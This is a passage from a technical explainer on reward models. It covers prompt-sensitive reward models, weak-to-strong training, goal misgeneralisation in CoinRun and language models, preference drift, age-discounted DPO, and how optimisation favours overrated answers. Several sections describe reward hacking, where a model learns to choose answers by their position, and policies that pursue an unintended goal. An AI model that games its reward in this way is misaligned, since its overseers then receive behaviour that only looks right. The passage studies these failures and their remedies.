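*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models respond to what a prompt asks for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote four prompts, each of which made a different answer the right one. In one task, about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer fits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one fits a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community workshop.

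Each prompt describes the wanted style, so the right ranking depends only on the prompt and the answers. A wrong ranking is therefore a failure on new inputs and does not reflect a change in anyone's taste.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four answers the same way, so it would get exactly half of the pairs right and pick the best answer a quarter of the time. Among the 24 reward models and scoring methods that Zhou and Li tested, the highest scores were 70% on pairs and 49% on picking the best of four. Reward models do use the prompt, but not reliably enough to serve users who want different things.

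The results also bear on how DPO generalises compared with an explicit reward model, a question the original DPO paper left open. Zhou and Li compared a reward model with a DPO model built on the same base, using the scores implied by the DPO model's probabilities. The reward model got 62.7% of pairs right and the DPO model 55.4%, not far above the 50% that a model ignoring the prompt would get. This comparison covers only scoring, and a DPO model may write suitable answers that it ranks badly.

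Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning often changed the ranking of the answers. The reward model with the best accuracy on pairs gave the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time. A much larger general-purpose language model, asked to rank all four answers at once, was almost as accurate on pairs but gave the same order only 16% of the time. So two tenants who want the same thing but word it differently could push training in different directions. But all the prompts and answers are synthetic and in English, and Zhou and Li acknowledge that the reward models might rank differently against each other on text from real users.

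A reward model that handles one kind of new input may still fail on another. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models. For each pair of models, they found the ten cases on which the two disagreed most and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judge which was right. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked near the top in RMGAP with 68% of pairs correct, came last here, agreeing with the judge 24.9% of the time. The model that LeVine and colleagues used agreed 36.7% of the time.

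Those percentages measure how often each reward model was judged right when it and another model preferred opposite answers, not its overall accuracy. One of the two models must be wrong in each disagreement, so the ten figures average almost exactly 50%. A model with a figure of 24.9% was judged wrong in most of its disagreements, but it may well be right in the many cases where the models agree. The ranking also depends on the judgments of a single AI judge.

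*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that many reward models for reasoning tasks get worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes, especially models that output only a score rather than a written critique. In RMGAP, however, the score-only models had the better balance of accuracy and consistency, so neither design seems safer in general.

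### Good accuracy that does not transfer

A company would normally check its reward model on comparisons it had set aside at random. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) show that this check can be very misleading. They study weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model learns from a smaller model's labels, as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The smaller model learns from the original labels on half of a dataset and labels the other half, and the larger model learns only from the smaller model's labels. Le and colleagues used three datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness, training on one dataset at a time and testing on the others in its group.

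In one case, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a smaller teacher model's labels for the HelpSteer3 dataset got 75.7% of held-out HelpSteer3 pairs right, slightly more than the teacher's 74.0%. On Anthropic's helpfulness data it got only 54.4%, compared with 72.6% when it was trained on Anthropic's own labels. It would have scored 61.0% there if it had learned from the original HelpSteer3 labels. The teacher's labels therefore account for a little over a third of the 18-point gap, and the change of dataset accounts for the rest. Averaged over all the transfers, the change of dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and the teacher's labels lowered it by another 1.2.

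Those 5.2 points reflect both input shift and differences in how the datasets were labelled. The average prompt is 565 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's data. People chose between two answers for Anthropic's data, several people graded each pair for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback, the third helpfulness dataset. Le and colleagues describe the shift as a combination of all these changes and do not try to separate them.

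Their remedy, ANCHOR, starts from the idea that a pretrained language model already represents much of what matters in judging an answer, and that training on a single dataset distorts those representations. During training they run each response through the reward model and through a frozen copy of the original model. The loss then has two parts:

loss = preference loss + λ · (mean squared distance between the two models' internal states)

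The internal states come from the last layer, and λ sets the strength of the pull. In the HelpSteer3 example, ANCHOR raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 54.4% to 61.2%, and also on HelpSteer3 itself. Across all 24 transfers, the average gap to a model trained on the target dataset's own labels fell only from 6.4 points to 5.5. On five transfers, ANCHOR did worse than the same training without it. In one of these, from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's data with Qwen models instead of Llama, the anchored model scored 56.8%, while its teacher and the unanchored model both scored 59.4%.

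### When the policy learns the wrong goal

A policy can fail on new inputs even if every reward it received was correct. Suppose all the company's training prompts came from people posing as tenants. An assistant that had learned to help whoever is asking would earn the same reward as one that had learned to help tenants. After launch, a landlord asks how to respond to a tenant's claim. The assistant that learned to help tenants writes a fluent and legally sound reply that serves the tenant.

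Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy stays competent on new inputs but pursues a goal other than the one training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from a failure of capability, in which the policy does nothing sensible. Under the paper's formal definition, a policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward on the new inputs and its behaviour is better explained as that of an agent optimising some reward than as that of a mechanism with no goal.

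The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a maze experiment, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. A third agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys and trained in levels where keys were scarce. In levels with plenty of keys, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned it nothing.

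Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce a robust skill, and some other goal must correlate with the reward in training but not later. Both conditions are easy to meet. Whether the policy then learns the other goal depends on details such as which goal is easier to learn.

There are now examples with language models, though they are artificial. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in the multiple-choice training questions is always A. The labels are correct, but the model learns to choose by position. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues first taught a small model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly if the question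 is labelled A and refuses if it is labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The model then played each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a mixture of policies with weights wᵢ. The expected reward in training is

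J = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where rᵢ is the average reward that policy i earns on the training inputs. (This J is unrelated to the change in judgement in the extended bound.) In their idealised version, training drives the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward towards zero. The sum contains nothing about what a policy does on other inputs. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that began with more weight gains on the other. The two tenants' assistants tie in just this way, so on this account training would strengthen whichever tendency was already more common in the reference policy.

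Because Barzdukas and colleagues planted both characters, their result shows only that such a failure is possible. Evidence from more natural tasks is more encouraging. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that policies trained with RLHF generalised better to unfamiliar inputs than policies that had only supervised fine-tuning, but produced less varied output. The better generalisation fits Stiennon and colleagues' success in moving from Reddit posts to news.

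Both findings can be true at the same time. If landlords make up 3% of users, the assistant could fail every one of them and its overall success rate would drop by only three percentage points.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and abstaining

The easiest remedy is to find the inputs on which the reward model is unreliable and either leave them out of training or pass them to a person. This works only as well as the method for detecting those inputs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs have translated responses. At LeVine and colleagues' error rates, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary pairs would flag only about 29 of the 100 translated pairs. It would also flag 45 ordinary pairs, so most of the flagged pairs would be ordinary.

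If the company already knows what is new, a simple rule will work better than the energy score, such as holding back everything in Polish or every document over ten pages. The energy score would be most useful against shifts that nobody has thought of, but LeVine and colleagues tested it only on translation and garbling.

If the company leaves contracts out of training, the policy will not learn the reward model's mistakes about them, but it will not learn anything else about them either. It will still answer questions about contracts unless the company sends those questions elsewhere.

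### Broadening the training prompts

If the reward model ranks answers to the new inputs correctly and the policy is at fault, the company can add such inputs to reinforcement learning without collecting any labels. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

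The new prompts have to be ones where the right goal and the wrong one lead to different responses. *CoinRun* (2023) trained its standard agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right, and the agent still misgeneralised. Likewise, another thousand questions from tenants would not improve the model's answers to landlords, but a few hundred questions from landlords might be enough.

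This requires the company to guess which feature of its prompts has misled the policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to avoid the guess by training the policy on the situations where its reward falls furthest below the best achievable. The early results were promising, but according to the paper, current techniques do not prevent goal misgeneralisation in all cases.

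In the games, the reward was correct wherever the coin lay, but the company's reward model may be wrong on landlords' questions. If it too has learned to favour tenants, training on those questions will make the assistant's bias worse, so the company should first check the reward model's rankings against people's.

### Reweighting by prompt frequency

If the labelled data contain some of the new inputs but too few, the company can retrain the reward model with a weight on the loss for each comparison. The weight is the prompt type's share of use divided by its share of the labelled data, the same ratio that enters the prompt factor. In the earlier example, contracts went from 10% of labelled prompts to 50% of use, so their weight is 5. Short questions went from 90% to 50%, so their weight is about 0.56.

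Weighting reduces the effective amount of labelled data, because a few comparisons now carry much of the total weight. A common estimate of the effective sample size divides the number of comparisons by the average squared weight, which is 2.78 here. By that estimate, 10,000 comparisons would be about as informative as 3,600 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting helps mainly if the reward model is too simple to fit both kinds of prompt at once. It cannot help with Polish contracts, because the labelled data contain none.

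For the policy the same correction is almost free, as the company can simply draw its training prompts in the new proportions.

### Regularising the reward model

Regularisation limits how much training changes a model. It suits a company that has no labels on the new inputs but whose base model was pretrained on plenty of similar text, for example in Polish. One such method, ANCHOR, added about 14% to training time in Le and colleagues' example.

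Simpler methods recovered part of ANCHOR's benefit. Without regularisation, the larger model in the Llama and HelpSteer3 setting beat its teacher by 1.5 points on Anthropic's data. Early stopping raised the margin to 3.8 points, penalising changes in the model's weights raised it to 4.2, and ANCHOR raised it to 8.2. On UltraFeedback, the weight penalty did slightly better than ANCHOR.

If the restraint is too strong, the reward model can't learn the preferences. Le and colleagues tried three strengths, and the weakest worked best. To choose a strength, the company could leave every prompt of one type, such as contracts in English, out of training and test on those. A random held-out sample would show little about how the model handles new types of prompt, since it contains the same types as the training data.

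Anchoring cannot add knowledge the base model never had. It also cannot reconcile two groups of labellers who want different things, which may be part of why the Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 did worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data.

### Collecting labels on deployed inputs

Collecting new comparisons on the inputs that users now send is the most expensive repair, but it works in the widest range of cases. For the Llama model tested on Anthropic's data, training on Anthropic's labels instead of the original HelpSteer3 labels raised accuracy from 61.0% to 72.6%. But Anthropic's dataset has more than 100,000 training pairs, so a company that labels a thousand contracts should expect a smaller gain.

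The company can learn more from those thousand labels by choosing the pairs carefully. One approach, suggested by Luo and colleagues' method, is to score many unlabelled pairs with two reward models and ask people to label those on which the scores conflict most. Each label then reveals an error in at least one of the models. These pairs are unusually hard, so the company still needs a random sample to estimate overall accuracy.

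The loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues found can leave labellers comparing answers that are nearly the same. Drawing some answers from the reference policy or another model gives them a clearer choice.

Labels on new inputs repair only the reward model, and the policy needs further reinforcement learning on those inputs before users notice a difference. Even then, each round covers only the inputs that have arrived so far. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built a model that shows this problem. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still performed poorly on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. Because the model was designed to behave this way, it is unknown how often ordinary models do the same.

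### If people's judgements have changed as well

The first four remedies all depend on the old labels still being correct. After parliament changes the deadline, a question about deposits looks as familiar as before, so a detector won't flag it. Broadening the prompts applies the old reward model to more situations. Reweighting changes how much each old label counts but not which answer it marks as better, and regularisation only affects how the reward model generalises from those labels.

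New labels are a partial exception because they reflect current standards. But the company would collect them only on the new inputs and would probably pool them with the old ones. Suppose 9,000 old comparisons favour the reassuring answer 70% of the time and 1,000 new ones favour it 30% of the time. The pooled figure is 66%, so a reward model that learned one overall preference would still favour reassurance. A more flexible model might learn that people dislike reassurance in answers about contracts and like it everywhere else. That would also be wrong, and it would be harder to notice because the reward model would fit both sets of labels.

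## Handling human judgements that change over time

When old and new labels follow different standards, the right repair depends on why the standards differ. There are four common reasons that have nothing to do with the model. (An assistant can also change its users' judgement, which takes different evidence to establish.)

### Four reasons for a change of standard

The facts may change, as when parliament moves the deposit deadline. This affects only the labels on that topic, not those about tone or damp walls, and the company can look up the date.

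The company may rewrite its labelling guidelines. Suppose that in month four it tells labellers to mark down unrequested legal warnings. Labels then change immediately on every topic, even though no labeller has changed their mind about warnings.

Labels may shift because the pool of labellers changes, even if no one's preferences do. Suppose 60% of freelancers but only 20% of housing lawyers prefer a reassuring answer to a plain one. If the pool goes from 80% freelancers and 20% lawyers to 30% freelancers and 70% lawyers, the share of labels favouring reassurance falls from 52% to 32%. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists changes in who is asked, new information and cultural trends among the causes of preference drift. A new pool may also read the same guidelines differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which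 one labeller may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

Finally, the same person may judge an answer differently after thinking about it for longer or acting on it. This is the hardest cause to recognise because, to an observer, a change of mind looks much like carelessness.

Good records make these causes much easier to separate. If the company stores the date, the guideline version and an anonymous labeller number with every label, it can compare labels given by the same people under the same guidelines at different times. If reassurance has lost support among both freelancers and lawyers, a change in the mix of labellers can't fully explain the decline.

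### How an outdated reward model fails

Suppose 5% of the company's comparisons depend on the deposit deadline. Under the old law, the reward model gets 90% of these right and 72% of all comparisons right. When the law changes, the correct choice in each deadline comparison reverses, so the reward model gets only 10% of them right. Its overall accuracy falls to 68% under the new law, but it still scores 72% on the old held-out labels.

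The reward model's confidence doesn't fall when the law changes, because it gives the same input and response the same scores as before. Further reinforcement learning would teach the assistant to state the wrong deadline more reliably.

Son and colleagues point out that if the company pools new labels with the old ones, ordinary training treats the conflict between them as noise. The reward model then gives only a weak signal about a question on which today's labellers may all agree.

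### Telling a change of mind from noise

The relabelling test depends on knowing how often people contradict themselves when nothing has changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by showing people pairs of hypothetical patients who needed a kidney and asking which should get the only one available. Eight facts described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and years of life to be gained. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts and patients reordered so that people would not remember them. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, which were about two days apart on average.

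People gave an answer other than their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when some facts favoured one patient and some the other.

That much noise can look like a real change in views when old pairs are relabelled. If a labeller gives their usual answer 90% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers to the same pair will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. Across the range that Keswani and colleagues found, the disagreement rate runs from 11% to 32%. A company that relabels 1,000 old pairs could therefore see 110 to 320 labels flip even if nobody's views have changed.

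The company can subtract this noise by asking the same people twice in each round. Let p₁ be the probability that a labeller picks A in the first round and p₂ the probability in the second. Two answers from one round disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Answers from different rounds disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average of the two within-round figures from the between-round figure leaves

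between − within = (p₁ − p₂)²

A change in labellers' views can be measured by how much more often their answers to the same pair disagree between rounds than within a round. This excess is zero if their views have not changed, however noisy their answers are. Suppose labellers give their usual answer 90% of the time and have reversed their view on a tenth of the pairs. Their answers then disagree 18% of the time within each round and 24.4% of the time between rounds, an excess of 6.4 percentage points. On each reversed pair, the probability of a given answer has changed by 0.8, from 0.9 to 0.1 or the reverse. The excess is the average of the squared change over all pairs, which here is 0.1 × 0.8². Because the change is squared, changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

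Keswani and colleagues' design would support this calculation, although their measure of stability pools all of a person's answers to a pair. The calculation assumes that labellers don't remember their earlier answers. If they remember them within a round but not between rounds, the calculation will overstate the change.

Six repeated pairs show little about how someone reasons, so Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They checked how often the models from different sessions made the same choice on 10,000 random pairs. Agreement fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12). Part of the disagreement must again be noise, since a model fitted to 60 noisy answers will vary by chance from one session to the next.

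When people were split at the median on each measure, 147 were stable on both and 153 were unstable on both. Neural networks, each trained on one person's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. For the unstable group, the error also grew with the number of questions since training in three out of four tests. This growth is better evidence of real change than the high error rate, because steady noise would make prediction equally hard at any time.

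Keswani and colleagues found that even people who answered consistently changed how they decided, relying more over successive sessions on the facts that mattered most to them. These people may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or practice may have clarified what they cared about. Developers should trust the early answers if people were tired, and the late ones if they had learned something. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

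In the experiment, members of the public judged invented cases in sessions that spanned at most two weeks. It therefore provides a good estimate of the amount of noise, but little evidence of how much people's views change in a year.

### What repeated ratings reveal

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to explain individual contradictions in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one person rated the same answer to the same prompt on different occasions and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted the cases mainly by whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content.

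| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 (57%) | A routine reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Misread answer or task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

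The last row, with 2% of contradictory labels, covers views that are real but not yet settled. The scheme has no class for people who held a settled view and then changed it for a good reason, so the 2% doesn't measure how many contradictory labels reflect a real change of mind. Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the classes by their own reading of the content and scores, without knowing what the raters were thinking. They looked only at contradictions, so they can't say how common each class is among ratings in general.

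The percentages depend heavily on what people rated. Of the 44 cases, the first class included all 18 that were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, but none of the 18 about taste, contested values or set tasks. When a label flips, the company should therefore look first at what the case is about. A flip on "Thanks, that helps" is very likely noise, but a flip on whether to threaten a landlord with court is worth asking the labeller about.

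Noise of this kind doesn't always average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. So if the company tightens its attention checks between two rounds of labelling, its harm ratings may rise even if no one has changed their mind. Raters' personal characteristics hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so the company would have to measure consistency with repeated items.

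### Judgements after reflection and use

Labellers usually judge an answer within minutes of reading it, before anyone has relied on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away, and again when they open an email on the same topic, which suggests that they may have acted on the answer. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart.

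Trust ratings changed in 40 of those conversations, falling in 32. The average change was −0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). Changes in relevance, accuracy, clarity and harmfulness were not significant at the 5% level. With five comparisons, Holm's correction would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.01, so the evidence for the fall in trust is weak. The second prompt also asked people whether they would now rate the conversation differently, which may have encouraged them to revise their ratings.

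The participants' reasons are more informative than the averages. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. This person had wanted a correct answer all along, so a company that gets such a report should correct the first label at once rather than keep it as a record of what people used to prefer.

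Another participant said that answering the repeated survey questions had made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed with them, and they became warier of its praise. The participant's standard itself changed, and it seems to have changed partly because the survey was measuring it. A company that repeatedly asks the same labellers to reconsider their judgements could change their standards in the same way.

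People's standards may also drift within a single sitting. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, study people who continuously score an AI agent as it learns a game. Ji and Chen suspect that people reward any sign of exploration at first and later expect purposeful play. Their main evidence is a set of plots in which the same person gives very different scores to similar behaviour. The plots do not show when the person gave each score, so random noise could produce a similar pattern.

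Their remedy is easy to apply and could be useful either way. They turn the scores into comparisons, and compare only behaviour that the person scored within the same five seconds, because a standard that shifts over ten minutes will barely change in five seconds. They count scores that differ by less than 5% of the range as ties. Comparisons of chat answers already have some of this protection, because a labeller who becomes stricter about everything will still pick the same answer. Comparisons won't help if the labeller starts to look for different qualities.

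### Discounting older labels

Once the company has good evidence that the standard has moved, it can retrain with less weight on older labels. Son and colleagues' method, non-stationary DPO, begins by making the reward depend on time:

P(A preferred to B | x, t) = σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t))

where t is the time of the judgement and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The company only needs the reward at the present time, T. The method therefore makes no attempt to reconstruct how the reward changed. It treats each old label as evidence about the present reward that loses value with age, and multiplies its loss by

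γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Labels from the most recent step keep their full weight. With γ at 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 13.5 steps, so if each step is a week, labels have a half-life of roughly three months.

The same weights work for a separate reward model. For DPO, Son and colleagues replace the reward with the score implied by the policy's probabilities, which gives

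loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(β log[π(A | x)/π_ref(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x)/π_ref(B | x)])

where A is the response the labeller picked. The only extra information the method needs is the date of each label.

Suppose the company has 100 labels on the choice between reassuring answer A and plain answer B. The 70 older labels all favour A and the 30 new ones all favour B. A reward model that gives every label the same weight will put the probability that people prefer A at 0.70. Now suppose the older labels are 24 steps older than the new ones and γ is 0.95. Each older label has a weight of 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29, so together they count as much as 20.4 new ones. The probability becomes

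20.4 / (20.4 + 30) ≈ 0.41

The reward model now gives B the higher score. But its predicted probability of 0.41 that a labeller prefers A suggests that current labellers are almost evenly divided, when all of them prefer B. The company would need a discount of about 0.88 to lower that probability to 0.10. If the older labels had been only 16 steps older than the newer ones, the reward model would still have scored A higher. The discount therefore shifts the scores gradually, and its value determines how soon B overtakes A.

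### How well discounting worked in experiments

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with seven billion parameters. They simulated all of the drift, so none of the experiments included real changes in people's judgements.

In one set of experiments, they spread 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback over 100 time steps and used two different reward models as labellers, one before a change point and one after it. They varied when the change happened and the share of comparisons on which the two labellers disagreed. When the labellers disagreed on at most 70% of the comparisons, discounting and ordinary DPO did about equally well. When they disagreed on nearly all of them and the change came late, discounting raised accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points.

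The weights help to explain this. If the change comes at step 81, only 20% of the labels follow the new standard, but with the discount of 0.95 that Son and colleagues used, these labels carry about 65% of the total weight. The new standard therefore has more influence than the old one, though the old one still has some. Son and colleagues report that accuracy stayed above 50%, the level expected from guessing, so the method avoided learning the old standard but did not always learn the new one well.

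Another experiment simulated gradual drift by moving the labels on survey questions about global issues step by step from the opinions of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting reached accuracies above 60%, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt, to help the model learn how opinions had moved, made no meaningful difference.

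In a third dataset, the labels switched from scoring helpfulness to scoring safety. For this dataset, Son and colleagues set the discount with a formula that uses the known date of the change. For a change at step 81, the formula gives a discount of about 0.76, which leaves labels from just before the change with less than 1% of the weight of the newest. The formula requires the date of the change, and a company that knows the date could discard the old labels outright.

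The exact discount may not matter much. In a small artificial problem, discounts from 0.5 to 0.97 all gave accuracies above 80%. A sliding window, which drops every label older than a fixed age, did about as well in the end but took longer to train and was more sensitive to the age chosen.

Any method that learns from past labels will lag behind a standard that is still changing. *PREFER* (2026), which adapts summaries of product reviews to each user, shows this in a simulation where a user's interest shifts steadily from one aspect of a product to another. The method's estimate of that interest follows the shift but stays behind because feedback arrives only after each summary.

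### The cost when nothing has changed

If people's judgements are stable, discounting older labels wastes useful evidence. With 10,000 labels spread evenly over 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the effective sample size is about 3,850, so the margin of error on an estimate would be about 1.6 times as wide as with equal weights.

Son and colleagues tested discounting on UltraFeedback with no change in the labels, and it matched ordinary DPO, evidently because the remaining data were enough for that task. They conclude that a company unsure whether preferences have drifted can use the method without harm. One test on 10,000 comparisons is not enough to support that conclusion, because discounting mainly harms performance on topics with few labels. Suppose the company collected 1,000 comparisons for a project on harassment by landlords, and they are now 60 steps old. Together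 they carry as much weight as 46 new ones. Unless the company has labelled more comparisons on the topic since, the topic will have almost no influence on training.

Theory offers some guidance on the choice of discount. For a simplified class of policies, Son and colleagues' guarantee uses

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

where B is the total distance that the true preferences move over T steps and d is the number of parameters that describe them. With no movement, B is zero, γ is 1 and the method becomes ordinary DPO. But the company would need to know B in advance. The guarantee is also weaker than the usual ones for fixed preferences. Its limit on the policy's shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many, whereas a limit that shrinks with the square root would need four times as many.

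### Choosing a remedy

Discounting is only one of the options, and for several causes of judgement shift it isn't the best.

| Approach | When it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel old pairs | The change affects a few known topics | It costs money, and new labels are noisy too |
| Discount by age | Judgement drifts slowly across many topics | It also weakens old labels that are still right |
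| Detect the change point | The change was sudden and nobody announced it | It needs a steady supply of comparable labels |
| Write down the standard | Facts or the company's own rules have changed | Models may not follow it, and taste is hard to put into words |

When parliament changes the deadline, the company can search its data for comparisons that mention deposits and relabel only those. Discounting all labels from before the new law would reduce the influence of thousands of valid labels about tone, while still giving some weight to the old deadline.

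When the company rewrites its guidelines, it knows the date and the new rule, so it can have labellers apply the new guidelines to a sample of old pairs and see where the verdicts change. If only pairs with unrequested legal warnings are affected, it can relabel those and keep the rest. When the labeller pool changes, the company should decide what mix of freelancers and lawyers it wants the labels to represent, then weight the labels by group to match. Weighting labels by their age would only favour whichever group it hired last.

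Changepoint detection looks for the date of an unannounced change. A simpler method is to update the model as soon as it makes an error. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a user's preferences switch a limited number of times, an agent that updates at its first error after each switch makes only about as many mistakes as there are switches. An agent that never uses feedback on its errors can accumulate losses in proportion to how long it runs. But the proof assumes that the feedback after an error reveals the right action. With labellers who depart from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, an agent that updated at every unexpected answer would react mostly to noise.

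A cumulative-sum test accumulates evidence over time. Suppose the company relabels 100 randomly chosen old pairs every week and wants to detect a fall in the reward model's accuracy from 72% to 66%. It keeps a running total, adding 0.19 whenever the reward model disagrees with a new label and subtracting 0.09 whenever it agrees, but never lets the total go below zero. (These steps are the logarithms of 0.34/0.28 and 0.72/0.66.) If the alarm is set to go off when the total reaches 4.6, standard approximations give one false alarm in roughly 13,000 labels, or about every two and a half years. The test would detect a real fall after about 440 labels on average, or between four and five weeks.

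The total usually starts its final climb near when the change happened, so the company also learns roughly which labels are older than the change. It still has to decide whether to relabel, discount or drop those labels. The method assumes that the pairs and the labellers stay comparable from week to week, since new hires could also set off the alarm.

Writing the standard down works best when the company can state it exactly. For example, the company can put the current deadline in the labellers' guidelines and in the instructions for a language model that grades answers, and update both the day the law changes. People can also inspect a written standard, which they can hardly do with a preference buried in thousands of comparisons. However, a reward model may not apply a written rule reliably. In Zhou and Li's tests, the best reward model ranked only 70% of pairs correctly when the prompt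 spelled out the wanted style. People will also interpret the words differently, so an instruction like "Don't be patronising" may produce labels no more uniform than before.

A reward model could instead infer the current standard from a handful of recent judgements in its input, without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that this can't work for unfamiliar standards if the examples record only which of two answers people chose, even with unlimited data. In theory, it becomes possible if the examples also record how long people took to choose. Response times may indicate how clear a preference is. Keswani and colleagues found that people who took longer tended to give less stable answers, though the link was modest.

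### When the newest judgement is not the best one

Discounting judgements by age assumes that newer ones are better guides, but sometimes they are worse. Labels from the end of a long session may reflect fatigue. A rewritten guideline may be a mistake that the company later withdraws. A news story about one dishonest landlord could make labellers favour threatening letters for a few weeks, and a steep discount on older labels would make that temporary preference the assistant's normal behaviour.

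Keswani and colleagues argue that how to treat a change in someone's judgements should depend on its cause. They suggest weighting recent labels more heavily when people have legitimately revised their views, and using training methods that tolerate noise when their answers merely fluctuate. Someone's later judgement of an answer's accuracy is better informed if they have since checked the answer against the law, but not if they have stopped reading the second half of each answer. Time spent per comparison would help to identify people who have stopped reading in full.

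The company can also ask labellers about their changed judgements. If a labeller picked answer A in March and answer B in September, the company can show them both choices, without saying which is newer, and ask which one they stand by and why. This is slow, so it makes sense only for a sample of the changes that matter most. Some labellers will defend neither choice, or say that both answers were fine. A label near 50% then describes their view better than either of the original labels.

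If the older standard turns out to be better, the company can still weight labels by time. Son and colleagues note that the discount can centre on any date, with labels losing weight the further they are from it in either direction. The discount formula doesn't determine that date, so the company has to choose it by deciding whose preferences should count.

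## Detecting the shift that the model's own optimisation causes

Even if the company has decided whose preferences count and has fresh labels that express them, reinforcement learning can lead the assistant away from those preferences, because it also reinforces behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

### Selection favours overrated responses

Suppose the reference policy writes 100 equally good answers to the deposit question. The reward model's score for each is the true quality plus an error, and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. A randomly chosen answer has an expected error of zero, but the highest-scoring answer has an expected error of about 1.25, because the largest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 1,000 equally good answers, the highest-scoring one has an expected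 error of about 1.6, although it is no better for the user than the others.

Best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, moves the policy by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 3.6 nats for n = 100. A random change of the same size would not do the same harm. Best-of-100 in effect gives each possible answer a new probability that depends on its rank. Randomly shuffling those new probabilities among equally likely answers would leave the KL divergence and the policy factor in Tang and colleagues' bound unchanged, but the expected error would return to zero. Reinforcement learning selects in a similar way, but gradually, over many updates.

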